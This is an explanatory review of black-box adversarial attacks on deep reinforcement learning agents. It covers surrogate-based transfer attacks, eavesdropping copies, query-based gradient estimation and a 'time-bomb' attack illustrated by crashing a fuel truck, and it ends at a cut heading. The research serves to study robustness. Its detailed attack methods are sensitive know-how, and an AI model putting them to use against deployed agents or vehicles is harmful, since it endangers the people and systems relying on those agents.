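# Black-box adversarial attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents: what is known, and whether and why the research has thinned out

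## What is a black-box attack on a reinforcement learning agent?

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to make a long series of decisions, such as the moves in a game or the steering of a robot. The trained system, called the agent, can fail badly when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its inputs or actions, which is known as an adversarial attack. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can use them to compute gradients, which show how a small change to each input would change the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither the weights nor the gradients.

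Researchers first demonstrated both white-box and black-box attacks on game-playing agents in 2017, and many people believe that work on black-box attacks has thinned out since. Whether it has depends partly on which attacks count as black-box, because papers use the term both for attackers who can train a near-copy of the agent in its own environment and for attackers who cannot even read the agent's inputs.

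### The loop of observation, action and reward

At each step $t$ the environment is in some state $s_t$, and the agent receives an observation $x_t$ of it. The agent's policy $\pi$, here a neural network, turns the observation into an action $a_t$ or into a probability for each possible action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward $r_t$. Training adjusts the network's weights so as to raise the expected return, the sum of rewards over an episode:

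$$R = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A second quantity, the action-value function, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,R \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\,]$$

Some agents use a deep Q-network (DQN), which outputs an estimate of this function for each action, and take the action with the highest estimate. Algorithms such as PPO and A3C instead train networks that output action probabilities.

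In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained agents on four Atari games, including the table-tennis game Pong. Each observation is the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, with each pixel's brightness given as a number from 0 to 1, so the agent receives 28,224 numbers per step. The actions are joystick moves, and in Pong the reward comes when one side wins a point. Simulated robots follow the same loop of observation, action and reward. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) worked with cars and drones in a simulator called Bullet-Safety-Gym, where the observation is a list of sensor readings and the action is a control command. Their environments also return a safety cost with the reward, and training has to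 keep that cost under a limit.

### Where an attacker can interfere

An observation attack replaces $x_t$ with $x_t + \delta_t$ before the policy receives it, without changing the true state. In Pong, for example, it alters the image of the ball but not the ball's position in the game. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) defines its attacker as someone who can alter observations but not the underlying state. An action attack leaves the observation unchanged and alters the action after the policy has chosen it. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, give the example of a car whose policy chooses a steering angle $\alpha$ but whose wheels receive $\alpha + \epsilon$.

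The choice of channel affects how much the attacker needs to know. Schott and colleagues note that changing an observation affects what happens next only if it changes the policy's decision. The attacker therefore has to find a change that this particular network responds to. Changing an action directly, such as a car's steering angle, alters the car's path whatever the network computes. Observation attacks are nonetheless among the most extensively studied, according to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

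Both kinds of attack target a trained agent whose weights are fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with rewards, observations or the environment during training so that the agent learns the wrong policy. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that learns to drive normally except when it meets a stop sign with a yellow sticker. Poisoning can also be black-box, but it is a separate problem because it requires access to the training process, which is over by the time the agent is in use.

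### Perturbations, budgets and gradients

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to the agent's input that an attacker chooses to cause harm. "Small" usually means that no input number changes by more than a budget $\epsilon$, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. On the Atari screen, a budget of 0.001 is less than the step of 1/255 between neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image, so the attacked picture and the original are identical when stored in that format.

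Budgets do not carry over from one task to another. Fan and colleagues allow changes of 0.05 to 0.20 on three of their car and drone tasks but only 0.003 to 0.007 in a driving simulator, because they apply the budget to raw sensor values. Other papers, such as *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), cap the overall length of $\delta$ (its $L_2$ norm) instead. A change of $\epsilon$ in each of $d$ inputs has length $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, or $168\epsilon$ for the Atari agent, so readers have to convert the budgets before comparing papers that use different caps. A cap on the sum of the sizes of all changes (the $L_1$ norm) permits large changes to a few pixels. Huang and colleagues found that the best use of such a budget in one Pong frame was to draw a false ball below the real one.

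An attacker with the weights can find a harmful $\delta$ in a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) for image classifiers:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ for the correct label and $J$ for the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For each input number, the sign of the gradient gives the direction that raises the loss, and the method moves the number in that direction by the full budget.

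The inputs to a policy don't come labeled with correct actions, so Huang and colleagues treated the agent's top-ranked action as correct, assuming that the agent plays well, and pushed the output away from it. A DQN agent chooses the action with the highest value. That choice stays the same under almost any tiny change of input, so its gradient is nearly always zero. The researchers therefore converted the values into probabilities, which vary smoothly, and took the gradient of those.

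Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied, it reads:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{k}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than $\epsilon$, and $\Pi$ clips the result to within the budget around the original input. Because the attacker computes a new gradient at each step, PGD can follow curves in the loss that a single step would overshoot. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images, found that the final losses were similar, and conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. PGD remains the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). A black-box attacker cannot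 compute $\nabla_x J$ for the agent, and black-box methods differ mainly in what they use instead.

### What guidance is worth

To get an idea of how much the gradient helps an attacker, suppose a policy scores "up" 0.30 above "down", and this gap is a weighted sum of 100 inputs, with weights of either +0.05 or −0.05. An attacker who knows the signs lowers each input with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and raises each input with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change reduces the gap by $0.05\epsilon$, so together they reduce it by $5\epsilon$, and the action flips once $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.06.

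An attacker without any guidance can only choose each sign at random, so most of the contributions cancel. The average shift is zero, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100} \times 0.05\epsilon = 0.5\epsilon$. With a budget just above 0.06, the attacker would have to guess all 100 signs correctly to flip the action. With a budget just above 0.12, 75 correct signs are enough, but random guessing gets that many only about once in 3.5 million attempts. Random signs flip the action a little under one time in five only once the budget passes 0.6, which is not a small change for inputs that run from 0 to 1.

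The middle case is the interesting one for black-box attacks because it shows that even a rough copy of the policy can help an attacker a great deal. An attacker whose copy correctly predicts 75 of the 100 signs needs only twice the budget of someone with the real weights.

The advantage grows with the size of the input. Goodfellow and colleagues calculated that the aligned shift is $\epsilon m n$ for $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$. The typical random shift grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. If the weights are equal in size, the aligned shift is $\sqrt{n}$ times the typical random shift, which is 10 times in the example and 168 times for the Atari agent.

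Real networks are not linear, however, so the figure of 168 is not a prediction. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random ones, which contradicts the assumption behind the linear argument. Guided changes still have more effect than unguided ones in experiments. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, found that random noise of up to 0.02 hardly affected a Pong agent, while FGSM changes of up to 0.001 were enough for a successful attack.

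### What the attacker has

"Black-box" refers to what the attacker lacks, so attacks with very different levels of access can share the name. The table lists the main levels, from most access to least, and what each would give the attacker in the 100-input example. A query is one input that the attacker submits to the agent to see the output.

| The attacker has | What this yields in the 100-input example |
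|---|---|
| The training environment, perhaps also the training algorithm | A home-made policy for the same task, whose weights may agree in sign with many of the agent's |
| Action scores for any input submitted | The sign of every weight, after 101 queries |
| Chosen actions only | Nothing from most queries, since a small nudge leaves the action as it was; information only near the point where the action switches |
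| Recorded behaviour | Material for fitting a copy, but only at observations that happened to occur |
| Observations only | Which inputs vary together, and nothing direct about the weights |
| Nothing except the format of the observations | Coin tosses, or a fixed pattern |

The early work belongs in the top row. Huang and colleagues considered one attacker who knows everything about the training except the random starting weights, and another who does not know the algorithm either. Both can train their own policies in the agent's environment. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* still uses the term this way. For example, a black-box attacker might train a DQN to balance a pole as a substitute for an unknown PPO agent. *SEBA* (2025), which concerns agents that work from pixels, defines black-box access as access without gradients or internal parameters.

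The distinction between scores and decisions comes from work on image classifiers, where *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) divides black-box attacks by whether the attacker sees the scores for all classes or only the final decision. For an agent, the scores are the action values or probabilities. Someone watching a robot move can often work out its actions but can't see the scores behind them.

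*Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) calls the top row unrealistic because it gives the attacker unlimited use of the environment. Its attackers can only eavesdrop. They all read the agent's observations, and some also read its actions, its rewards or both. These differences in access could arise in practice. For example, a vehicle may send camera images to a server over one channel and receive its actions over another, and either channel may be encrypted. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) extends to the last row. One of its attackers reads and alters the observations of a team of agents. The other alters them without seeing them, knowing only how many agents there are, how many numbers each one receives and the range of those numbers. The paper compares this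 second attacker to someone who feeds false signals to a GPS receiver without seeing its readings.

The levels can't be strictly ranked, because access to the environment and access to the agent are different resources. Fan and colleagues give their attacker twenty recorded episodes for each controller and no queries, which resembles the fourth row. But the attacker also trains in an environment matched to the task and collects rewards there, which is close to the first row. There is no general way to say whether this is more or less access than a thousand queries without the environment, and the label "black-box" covers both. Demontis and colleagues reserve "black-box" for attackers with no knowledge of the system, and call everything between that and full knowledge "gray-box". By their usage, Huang's two attackers and the eavesdroppers are all gray-box.

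Andam and colleagues argue that an attack that needs less information applies to more systems, though it is harder to design and typically does less damage. That seems right about information, but every observation attacker in the table must also be able to change what the agent receives. Inkawhich and colleagues describe this ability as an assumption common to all the threat models of their time. Andam and colleagues explicitly leave aside how an attacker would get it, which may require compromising a sensor even when the attack needs no knowledge.

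### How an agent differs from an image classifier

An attack on an image classifier succeeds when it causes a wrong label, but an attack on an agent is measured by the reward the agent loses, as Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. A wrong action doesn't always lose any reward. If an attacker changes a single action from $a$ to $a'$ in state $s$ and then leaves the agent alone, the expected loss from that step on is $Q^{\pi}(s,a) - Q^{\pi}(s,a')$, where $Q^{\pi}$ is the agent's action-value function. In a Pong episode that Lin and colleagues show, a perturbation at a critical moment turns "up" into "down" and the agent misses the ball, but a perturbation while the ball is far from the paddle doesn't reduce the reward. Kos and Song note that Pong's six actions have only three distinct effects, so some changes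 of action make no difference at all.

The timing of an attack matters, and an episode of $L$ steps gives an attacker $2^L$ ways to choose which steps to perturb. Lin and colleagues attacked only when the gap between the network's ratings of its best and worst actions passed a threshold. This did as much damage as attacking every step, with about a quarter of the perturbations. Kos and Song used the network's estimate of future reward in a similar way, and found that about 120 perturbations per episode timed by this estimate were much more effective than 125 applied at every tenth frame. Both methods rely on network outputs that many black-box attackers don't have, so those attackers must find a substitute for the timing signal as well as for the gradient.

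An agent's errors also compound, unlike a classifier's, because a wrong action changes the state and therefore everything the agent observes afterwards. A car pushed towards the edge of the road may reach positions that were rare in training, where its policy is poor even without further interference. This dependence also makes an attack harder to prepare. Inkawhich and colleagues observe that an attacker can approximate a classifier's training data fairly easily, whereas an agent's data depend on its own actions and the environment's responses. However, successive observations are similar, so an attacker can save work by reusing perturbations. When Kos and Song computed a perturbation on every tenth frame and reused it on the nine frames in between, the attack was as effective as when they computed a new one for every frame.

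The damage an attack does can be hard to measure. A robot's total safety cost for an episode is its rate of violations per step multiplied by the number of steps, so an attack that crashes the robot early may show a lower total than one that leaves it driving badly for longer. When episode lengths change, Fan and colleagues therefore report the violation rate and the share of episodes that end early alongside the total.

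## Does an attack built on a copy of the agent work on the original?

An attack built on a copy often works on the original agent, but it usually does less damage than an attack that uses the agent's own weights, and in some tests it does barely more damage than random noise. In this kind of attack, called a transfer attack, the attacker first obtains a surrogate, a network that stands in for the agent and whose weights the attacker has. The attacker then computes a white-box perturbation on the surrogate, for example with FGSM, and adds it to the observation the real agent is about to receive. The calculation treats the surrogate's top-ranked action as the correct one, so it needs nothing from inside the agent. Transfer attacks differ mainly in how the attacker obtains the surrogate.

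### The first tests

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, tested transfer between two DQNs on a version of Pong with three actions. At regular intervals during training, they took a snapshot of the agent's network, drew 100 observations from its store of past play, and computed perturbations meant to make it choose a different action. They used FGSM and another white-box method, the Jacobian saliency map algorithm, which changes only the pixels that most influence the output. More than 70% of the perturbations also affected a second network with a similar design.

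This test favoured the attack because both networks learned from the same recorded play, which an outside attacker would rarely have. The 70% is the share of perturbations that had an effect, not the share of points lost.

Behzadan and Munir also attacked an agent while it was still learning. They trained a replica alongside it on the same observations and used the replica's gradients to compute perturbations that steered the agent towards the moves of a policy trained to lose. The agent's score soon fell below that of an unattacked agent and stayed there. This is a poisoning attack, but it shows that a copy can be useful even while the original's weights keep changing.

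Huang and colleagues ran a broader test a month later, on agents that had finished training. They used four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and three training algorithms (DQN, A3C and TRPO, which limits how far each update can change the policy). For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights and kept up to three of the best. For every pair of policies, they computed perturbations on one, applied them to the other, and averaged the attacked agent's score over ten episodes.

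Huang and colleagues found that perturbations from a policy trained with the same algorithm but a different random initialization did less damage than white-box ones, and perturbations from a policy trained with a different algorithm did even less. Even those from a different algorithm significantly reduced the score in most games, especially with larger perturbation budgets. They reported the results as curves rather than in a table, so there are no exact figures for how much weaker the attack became in each case.

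Perturbations with an $L_1$ budget, which change a few pixels by a lot, were an exception. For most games and algorithms, they worked nearly as well when computed from a policy trained with a different algorithm as when computed from the agent's own weights. This is probably because such a perturbation can add something meaningful to the image, like the false ball in Pong, and any policy that plays Pong well has to respond to a ball.

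All of Huang's policies shared one network design, so both attackers had the advantage of a surrogate with the target's architecture, even the one who did not know the target's training algorithm. Training each A3C or TRPO policy also took 200 million steps in the game. An attacker can run that many steps in an Atari simulator, but not on a company's private robot or trading system.

### Copies made by eavesdropping

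Inkawhich and colleagues asked whether an attacker could do without the environment. Their idea was that a surrogate doesn't have to perform the agent's task at all, as long as it uses the input in a similar way. They wrote the goal as choosing a surrogate $M$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\nabla_x J_M(x_i) - c\,\nabla_x J_T(x_i)\big\|$$

where $T$ is the agent and $c$ is an unknown scaling constant. The scale doesn't matter for FGSM, which uses only the signs. An attacker can't minimise this expression directly, because it contains the agent's gradients. The attacker instead picks a related task that eavesdropping makes possible, trains a network on it, and hopes that the gradients come out similar.

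The researchers tried three such tasks on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest, against DQN and PPO agents. For comparison, they trained a full surrogate in the environment, as Huang did.

| The attacker reads | The surrogate learns to predict | Damage compared with a full surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Observations and actions | The agent's next action (an "imitator") | About the same in all four games |
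| Observations and rewards | The discounted reward still to come (an "assessor") | Similar, but generally only with a larger budget |
| Observations only | The next screen image (a "psychic") | Generally less; about the same in Breakout |

The result in the last row is surprising because this attacker doesn't know the agent's goal or even which actions it has. The attack can work because a paddle's movement from one frame to the next reveals which action the agent took, so a network that predicts the next frame has to learn something about the policy. Inkawhich and colleagues think the attack worked best in Breakout because nothing on that screen moves independently of the agent's play. In Seaquest, the fish move by themselves, and the network has to predict them too.

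An attacker who sees both actions and rewards can also choose when to attack. For each possible action, one network predicts the next screen and the assessor estimates the reward that would follow. The attacker perturbs the observation only when these estimates differ by more than a threshold. This did much more damage than attacking at random times, but less than timing the attack with a full surrogate, which had learned the consequences of its own mistakes by trial and error.

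An attacker who eavesdrops uses a large amount of recorded play instead of the environment. The researchers filled a buffer with 100,000 examples, trained on it for 30 passes in batches of 64, and repeated this for 2.5 million training iterations in total. If one iteration is one batch, that is about 53 buffers, or 5.3 million observed steps.

### Copying scores and sequences

An imitator sees only which action the agent chose. Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a surrogate on the agent's scores for all actions. They converted the agent's scores $q_i$ for each observation into probabilities $p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(q_i/\tau)$, where $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in score count, and trained the surrogate's probabilities $\hat p_i$ to match by minimising

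$$\sum_i \sum_a p_i(a)\,\ln\frac{p_i(a)}{\hat p_i(a)}$$

An agent's scores contain information that its actions lack. If an agent rates "up" at 1.00 and "down" at 0.98, a small perturbation might reverse its choice, but if it rates "down" at 0.10, reversing the choice would be much harder. A record of its actions shows "up" in both cases. In TORCS, a driving simulator, perturbations from surrogates trained on the agent's scores did more damage than perturbations from independently trained policies, whether or not the surrogate had the agent's network design. This method requires access to the agent's scores, and an attacker with that access can also estimate the gradient directly from queries, as Xiao and colleagues did in other experiments.

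Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) returned to an attacker that only watches the agent in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*. The attacker can't query the agent and has no access to the training environment, the algorithm or the weights. It records 500 episodes of observations and actions and uses them to train a sequence-to-sequence model, a type of network then common in machine translation. The model predicts either the agent's next action or its next ten from past observations, past actions and the current observation.

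The predictions were accurate. For DQN agents, on play that the model had not seen in training, the results were:

| Game | Next action | Next ten actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 93% | 83% |
| Space Invaders | 86% | 82% |
| Pong | 97% | 97% |

### When random noise does as well

Zhao and colleagues then computed FGSM and PGD perturbations on the model and applied them to the agents. Scores fell as the perturbations grew, much as in earlier papers, but random Gaussian noise of the same size often reduced the scores nearly as much. In Cartpole, the computed perturbations changed the agent's action more often than noise did, but the extra changes evidently reduced its reward only a little.

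The results also varied widely between runs, depending on how much danger the agent was in when the attack began. An $L_2$ budget of 0.8 was enough to make the Pong agent fail, but the Space Invaders agent failed only at 4.0 or more. The attacker changes only the current frame, so these budgets allow changes of about 0.01 and 0.05 per pixel if spread evenly over the frame's 7,056 pixels.

The near-tie in Cartpole is partly due to the observation having only four numbers. By the $\sqrt{n}$ rule, even an attacker with the agent's own weights would shift the agent's output only twice as much as noise would. The same rule gives a factor of 84 for one Atari frame, so the result for Pong and Space Invaders needs another explanation.

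One possible explanation is that the agents were fragile. Inkawhich and colleagues found that small uniform noise significantly reduced the scores of ordinary Atari agents, perhaps because game images are so clean that the agents never learn to cope with anything else. If an agent fails when its input looks unfamiliar, it matters little how carefully the attacker chooses the change to that input. To separate this fragility from transfer, Inkawhich's team first trained all the agents in their main experiments with random noise. Their eavesdropping attacks still worked on these agents, which is better evidence for transfer than a falling score on an ordinary agent.

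Zhao and colleagues write that earlier attacks, too, were only marginally better than noise. Their experiments don't show this, since the perturbations came from their own prediction models. Kos and Song's white-box attacks on Pong contradict the claim, because they clearly beat noise. It may not hold for every task either, since Xiao and colleagues found a fixed pattern of random noise ineffective in TORCS. But Zhao and colleagues are right that an attack needs a noise baseline. Without one, a fall in score doesn't show that the surrogate contributed anything, and Huang's transfer curves have no such baseline.

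### The time bomb

Because the model predicts ten actions ahead, an attacker can use it to target a later action. Zhao and colleagues perturbed a single observation at time $t$ to change the predicted action at $t+m$, leaving all later observations unchanged. They call this a time-bomb attack, and give the example of someone who wants an autonomous truck full of explosive fuel to crash five seconds later, so that they have time to get away.

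The perturbation immediately sends the agent along a different path, which leads to a different action at the chosen step. The researchers built the perturbations using a model of a DQN agent and applied them to agents trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C, and with Rainbow, an extended form of DQN. The attack worked better on A2C than on Rainbow, and better in Space Invaders than in Pong.

These tests used a budget of 0.3 on inputs that run from 0 to 1, and success rates were consistently above 70% only with budgets over 0.7. Changes that large are easy to see. The experiment also counted any change of action at the chosen step as a success, even if the new action did no harm, and Zhao's team note that the change often reduced the agent's reward only slightly. Making a truck crash at a chosen time would require causing a particular bad action at that time, which is considerably harder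 than causing any change of action.

### How an accurate copy can have the wrong gradients

A model could predict 97% of an agent's actions and still be a poor guide to attacking it. Accuracy depends on the model's outputs for observations that occur in normal play, while an attack depends on how the output changes when an observation is altered in ways that never occur in normal play.

Suppose that in every recorded frame of Pong the opponent's paddle is level with the ball. The agent chooses its actions based on the ball, but a surrogate could learn to use the opponent's paddle instead and still predict every recorded action correctly. The surrogate's gradient would then be zero for the ball's pixels and large for the paddle's. An attacker following that gradient would alter the paddle's pixels, which have no effect on the agent's actions.

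More generally, write the surrogate as $g(x) = f(x) + h(x)$, where $f$ is the agent and $h$ is the error. If the surrogate matches the agent on every recorded observation, $h$ is zero at all of them. The attacker uses $\nabla g = \nabla f + \nabla h$, and the recordings limit $\nabla h$ only in the directions in which recorded observations differ from each other. A Pong observation has 28,224 numbers, but almost all the variation comes from the positions of one ball and two paddles. FGSM changes every pixel separately, so most of its perturbation lies in directions that the training data don't constrain. The attack transfers to the extent that networks trained on similar tasks happen to have similar gradients in those directions.

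In the 100-input example, a surrogate that gets a share $p$ of the signs right produces a perturbation that shifts the gap between the two actions by $5(2p-1)\epsilon$. With 55 of the 100 signs correct, the shift is $0.5\epsilon$, about the size that random signs typically produce. Such a surrogate could predict the agent's actions perfectly and still produce perturbations no stronger than noise.

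The share of signs a surrogate must get right drops quickly as the number of inputs grows. For a single Atari frame of 7,056 pixels, the surrogate matches noise at about 50.6%, and at 60% it would have 17 times the effect of noise. If the linear approximation is even roughly correct, Zhao's near-tie in Pong means either that the model's gradients were almost unrelated to the agent's, or that the agent was failing for some other reason. I find the second more plausible because Inkawhich's ordinary agents were so sensitive to noise.

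A surrogate trained on recordings of the agent also becomes less accurate as the attack proceeds, because the attack pushes the agent into situations missing from the recordings. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is why their attacks weakened over time. Such a surrogate is also a poor guide to which wrong action would do the most harm, because a good agent seldom takes bad actions and the recordings contain few examples of them. A surrogate trained in the environment has an advantage here because it made many mistakes while learning.

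Optimizing a perturbation further against the surrogate doesn't necessarily make it more effective against the original agent. Inkawhich and colleagues expected iterated FGSM to do more damage than the single-step version, but it didn't. They suggest that repeated steps fit the perturbation to peculiarities of the surrogate that the agent doesn't share.

### A learned attack from 2026

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, from February 2026, also uses substitute policies, but trains a transformer, called AAT, to generate the perturbations instead of taking them directly from a substitute's gradients. In the black-box setting, the attacker has access to the unattacked environment and trains the substitute policies in it. The attacker then attacks these substitutes with FGSM, three other existing methods and random noise, and records 40,000 episodes of observations,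 actions and perturbations. AAT learns from these recordings which perturbations did the most harm.

AAT differs from a single-step attack in two ways. It reads the recent history through three windows, of 5, 10 and 20 steps in the default setting, so that each perturbation can build on the previous ones. It also estimates the advantage $A$ of each perturbation, meaning how much more harm it does than would be expected in that situation, and compresses the estimate:

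$$\tilde{A} = \frac{A}{1 + \lambda |A|}$$

Small advantages stay almost unchanged, but no estimate can exceed $1/\lambda$ in size. This limit keeps the transformer from targeting estimates that are far too high, which can occur in unfamiliar situations. During the attack, another network predicts the highest advantage available in the current situation, and the transformer produces a perturbation to match that prediction.

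The table gives average scores for the DQN agents over ten runs. Lower scores mean a stronger attack, and Pong scores run from −21 to 21.

| Game | No attack | FGSM with the agent's weights | FGSM from a substitute | AAT from a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 355.8 | 34.3 | 118.3 | 28.3 |
| Pong | 19.8 | −20.3 | 18.4 | −18.3 |
| Chopper Command | 3,556 | 401 | 2,015 | 569 |

The most striking results are in the Pong row. FGSM with the agent's weights makes an agent that almost always wins lose almost every time, while FGSM from a substitute lowers its score by less than two points. AAT does almost as much damage as FGSM with the weights, and did so against A3C, TRPO and PPO agents as well, bringing their scores to between −16 and −19. The paper also reports results for Seaquest, Qbert and Space Invaders, but most of the black-box averages for those games match the white-box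 ones to two decimal places. That looks like a copying error, so those games are not good evidence either way.

None of these three tables includes results for random noise, a comparison Zhao and colleagues had asked for seven years earlier. In Pong, at least, noise alone probably doesn't explain the results, because the badly aimed FGSM perturbations had so little effect. AAT has an advantage over a plain transfer attack because it records the agent's actions during the attack and uses them to choose later perturbations. But it depends heavily on the attacks it learns from. In a separate test on Seaquest, a version trained only on episodes from random attacks lowered the DQN agent's score only from 2,385 to 2,326.

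The researchers give two reasons why perturbations from substitutes fail. The substitute's gradients don't match the way the agent makes decisions, which is the problem of wrong gradients described above. The perturbations also overfit the substitute, which is Inkawhich's explanation for the weakness of iterated attacks.

The paper's own results don't fit the second reason well. If overfitting were the main problem, FGSM should transfer relatively well, because it takes only one step. EDGE, one of the rival methods, optimises each perturbation over many steps and should transfer badly. Yet in Pong, EDGE attacks built on a substitute cut the DQN agent's score to −9.2, while FGSM left it at 18.4. EDGE also transferred better in Breakout, though not in Chopper Command. The methods also differ in when they attack, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of overfitting.

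A researcher with both networks could test the first reason directly by counting how often the signs of their gradients agree. The closest thing so far is a set of images by Inkawhich and colleagues showing the screen regions each network relies on. In Seaquest, the imitator's regions looked most like the agent's, while the assessor relied less on the agent's own submarine and more on the objects around it. This matches the ranking of their attacks by success, but the images were compared by eye.

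## Can an attacker find a harmful perturbation by querying the agent?

An attacker can find a harmful perturbation by querying the agent if the agent returns its scores for all the actions. In Atari games and a driving simulator, researchers have found harmful perturbations with a few hundred to several thousand queries per frame. This is harder while the agent is playing, because a new frame arrives before most searches finish. Queries measure the agent itself, so the attacker doesn't depend on a surrogate having the right gradients.

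### Measuring the gradient

The most direct query attack measures the gradient that a white-box attacker would compute. Let $L(x)$ be the loss the attacker wants to raise, calculated from the agent's scores for input $x$. To measure the effect of input number $i$, the attacker raises it by a small amount $h$ and queries the agent, then lowers it by $h$ from its original value and queries again. If $e_i$ stands for a change of 1 in input $i$ alone, the two results are

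$$L(x \pm h e_i) = L(x) \pm h\,\partial_i L + \frac{h^2}{2}\,\partial_i^2 L \pm \frac{h^3}{6}\,\partial_i^3 L + \dots$$

Subtracting one from the other cancels $L(x)$ and the squared term, which leaves

$$\frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h} = \partial_i L + \frac{h^2}{6}\,\partial_i^3 L + \dots$$

The error falls with the square of $h$, so halving $h$ cuts it to about a quarter. An attacker could instead compare every raised input with the same single query of the original, as in the 100-input example that needed 101 queries. That nearly halves the number of queries, but the error then falls only in proportion to $h$.

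An Atari agent has 28,224 inputs, so one full gradient estimate takes 56,448 queries, two per input. One estimate is enough for a single FGSM step, but ten steps of PGD would take over half a million queries. An attacker who alters only the newest of the four frames needs 14,112 queries per estimate.

Xiao and colleagues reduced the number of queries by concentrating on pixels with large gradients. They observed that these pixels cluster in certain regions in an image classifier. Their method measures the gradient at randomly chosen pixels, keeps those where it exceeds a threshold $\theta$, measures the neighbours of those pixels, and repeats. In the driving simulator TORCS, this took about 1,230 queries per image with 10 rounds and about 6,000 with 100 rounds, compared with 14,112 when measuring every pixel. The sampling method could do as much damage as measuring every pixel, which did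 more damage than perturbations transferred from independently trained policies.

With 10 rounds, the method measures only about 600 of the 7,056 pixels. If it finds all $S$ pixels whose gradient is at least $\theta$, the total error over $n$ pixels is at most

$$S\,C h^2 + (n - S)\,\theta$$

where $C$ depends on how sharply the loss curves. The first term is the measurement error and the second comes from the pixels it skipped. The guarantee is weaker than it looks, because a search from random pixels may miss an isolated region with large gradients.

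### Searching without the gradient

An attacker doesn't need the full gradient, which gives the effect of every input, to change one action. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, which picks a random direction, such as a single pixel, and adds a fixed step. If the score of the correct class falls, SimBA keeps the change. Otherwise, it tries subtracting the step. It never uses the same direction twice, and each step takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average.

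How many queries this saves depends on the perturbation budget. In the 100-input example, with a budget of 0.3, each correct change closes 0.015 of the 0.30 gap between the two actions, so SimBA flips the action after about 20 steps and 30 queries. With a budget of 0.12, it needs about 50 steps and 75 queries. With a budget just above 0.06, it has to change all 100 inputs, which takes about 150 queries, more than measuring every sign would take.

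Guo and colleagues tested SimBA on a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. SimBA needed 1,665 queries on average when it changed single pixels, and 1,283 when it used smooth waves across the image instead. Waves work better because 98% of them lower the classifier's score for the correct label when added or subtracted, compared with 73% of single pixels. They suggested that a similar method might work on policy networks, but didn't try it.

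Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses one query per step. It begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raised or lowered by the maximum allowed amount. At each step, it picks a square at a random position, sets the pixels inside to their original values plus or minus that amount, and keeps the change if the correct class's score falls relative to that of the highest-scoring other class. The squares shrink as the search goes on.

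Squares suit networks that scan an image with small square filters, because a uniform patch can shift all of a filter's inputs in the same direction. Atari agents usually have square filters too, so the same reasoning should apply to them. On one ImageNet network, Square Attack averaged 73 queries, compared with 339 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels. Across three ImageNet networks, its average ranged from 31 to 197 queries. The median for the easiest network was 1, so the opening stripes fooled it on at least half the images before any search.

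The number of queries needed has continued to fall. In September 2026, *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* reported median query counts of 116 for SimBA, 67 for Square Attack and 50 for a new method, RIBA, on small colour images with 3,072 input numbers. Measuring the full gradient for such an image would take 6,144 queries. RIBA trains one component to generate perturbations and another to predict how well they will work. It updates the generator 120 times and the predictor 40 times for each query, so its low query count doesn't necessarily make it fast.

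SimBA, Square Attack and RIBA all need the model's output scores. Their query counts come from attacks on classifiers, so they are only a rough guide to how many queries an attack on an agent would need. Square Attack is also a check for defences that merely hide the gradient.

### When the attacker sees only the chosen action

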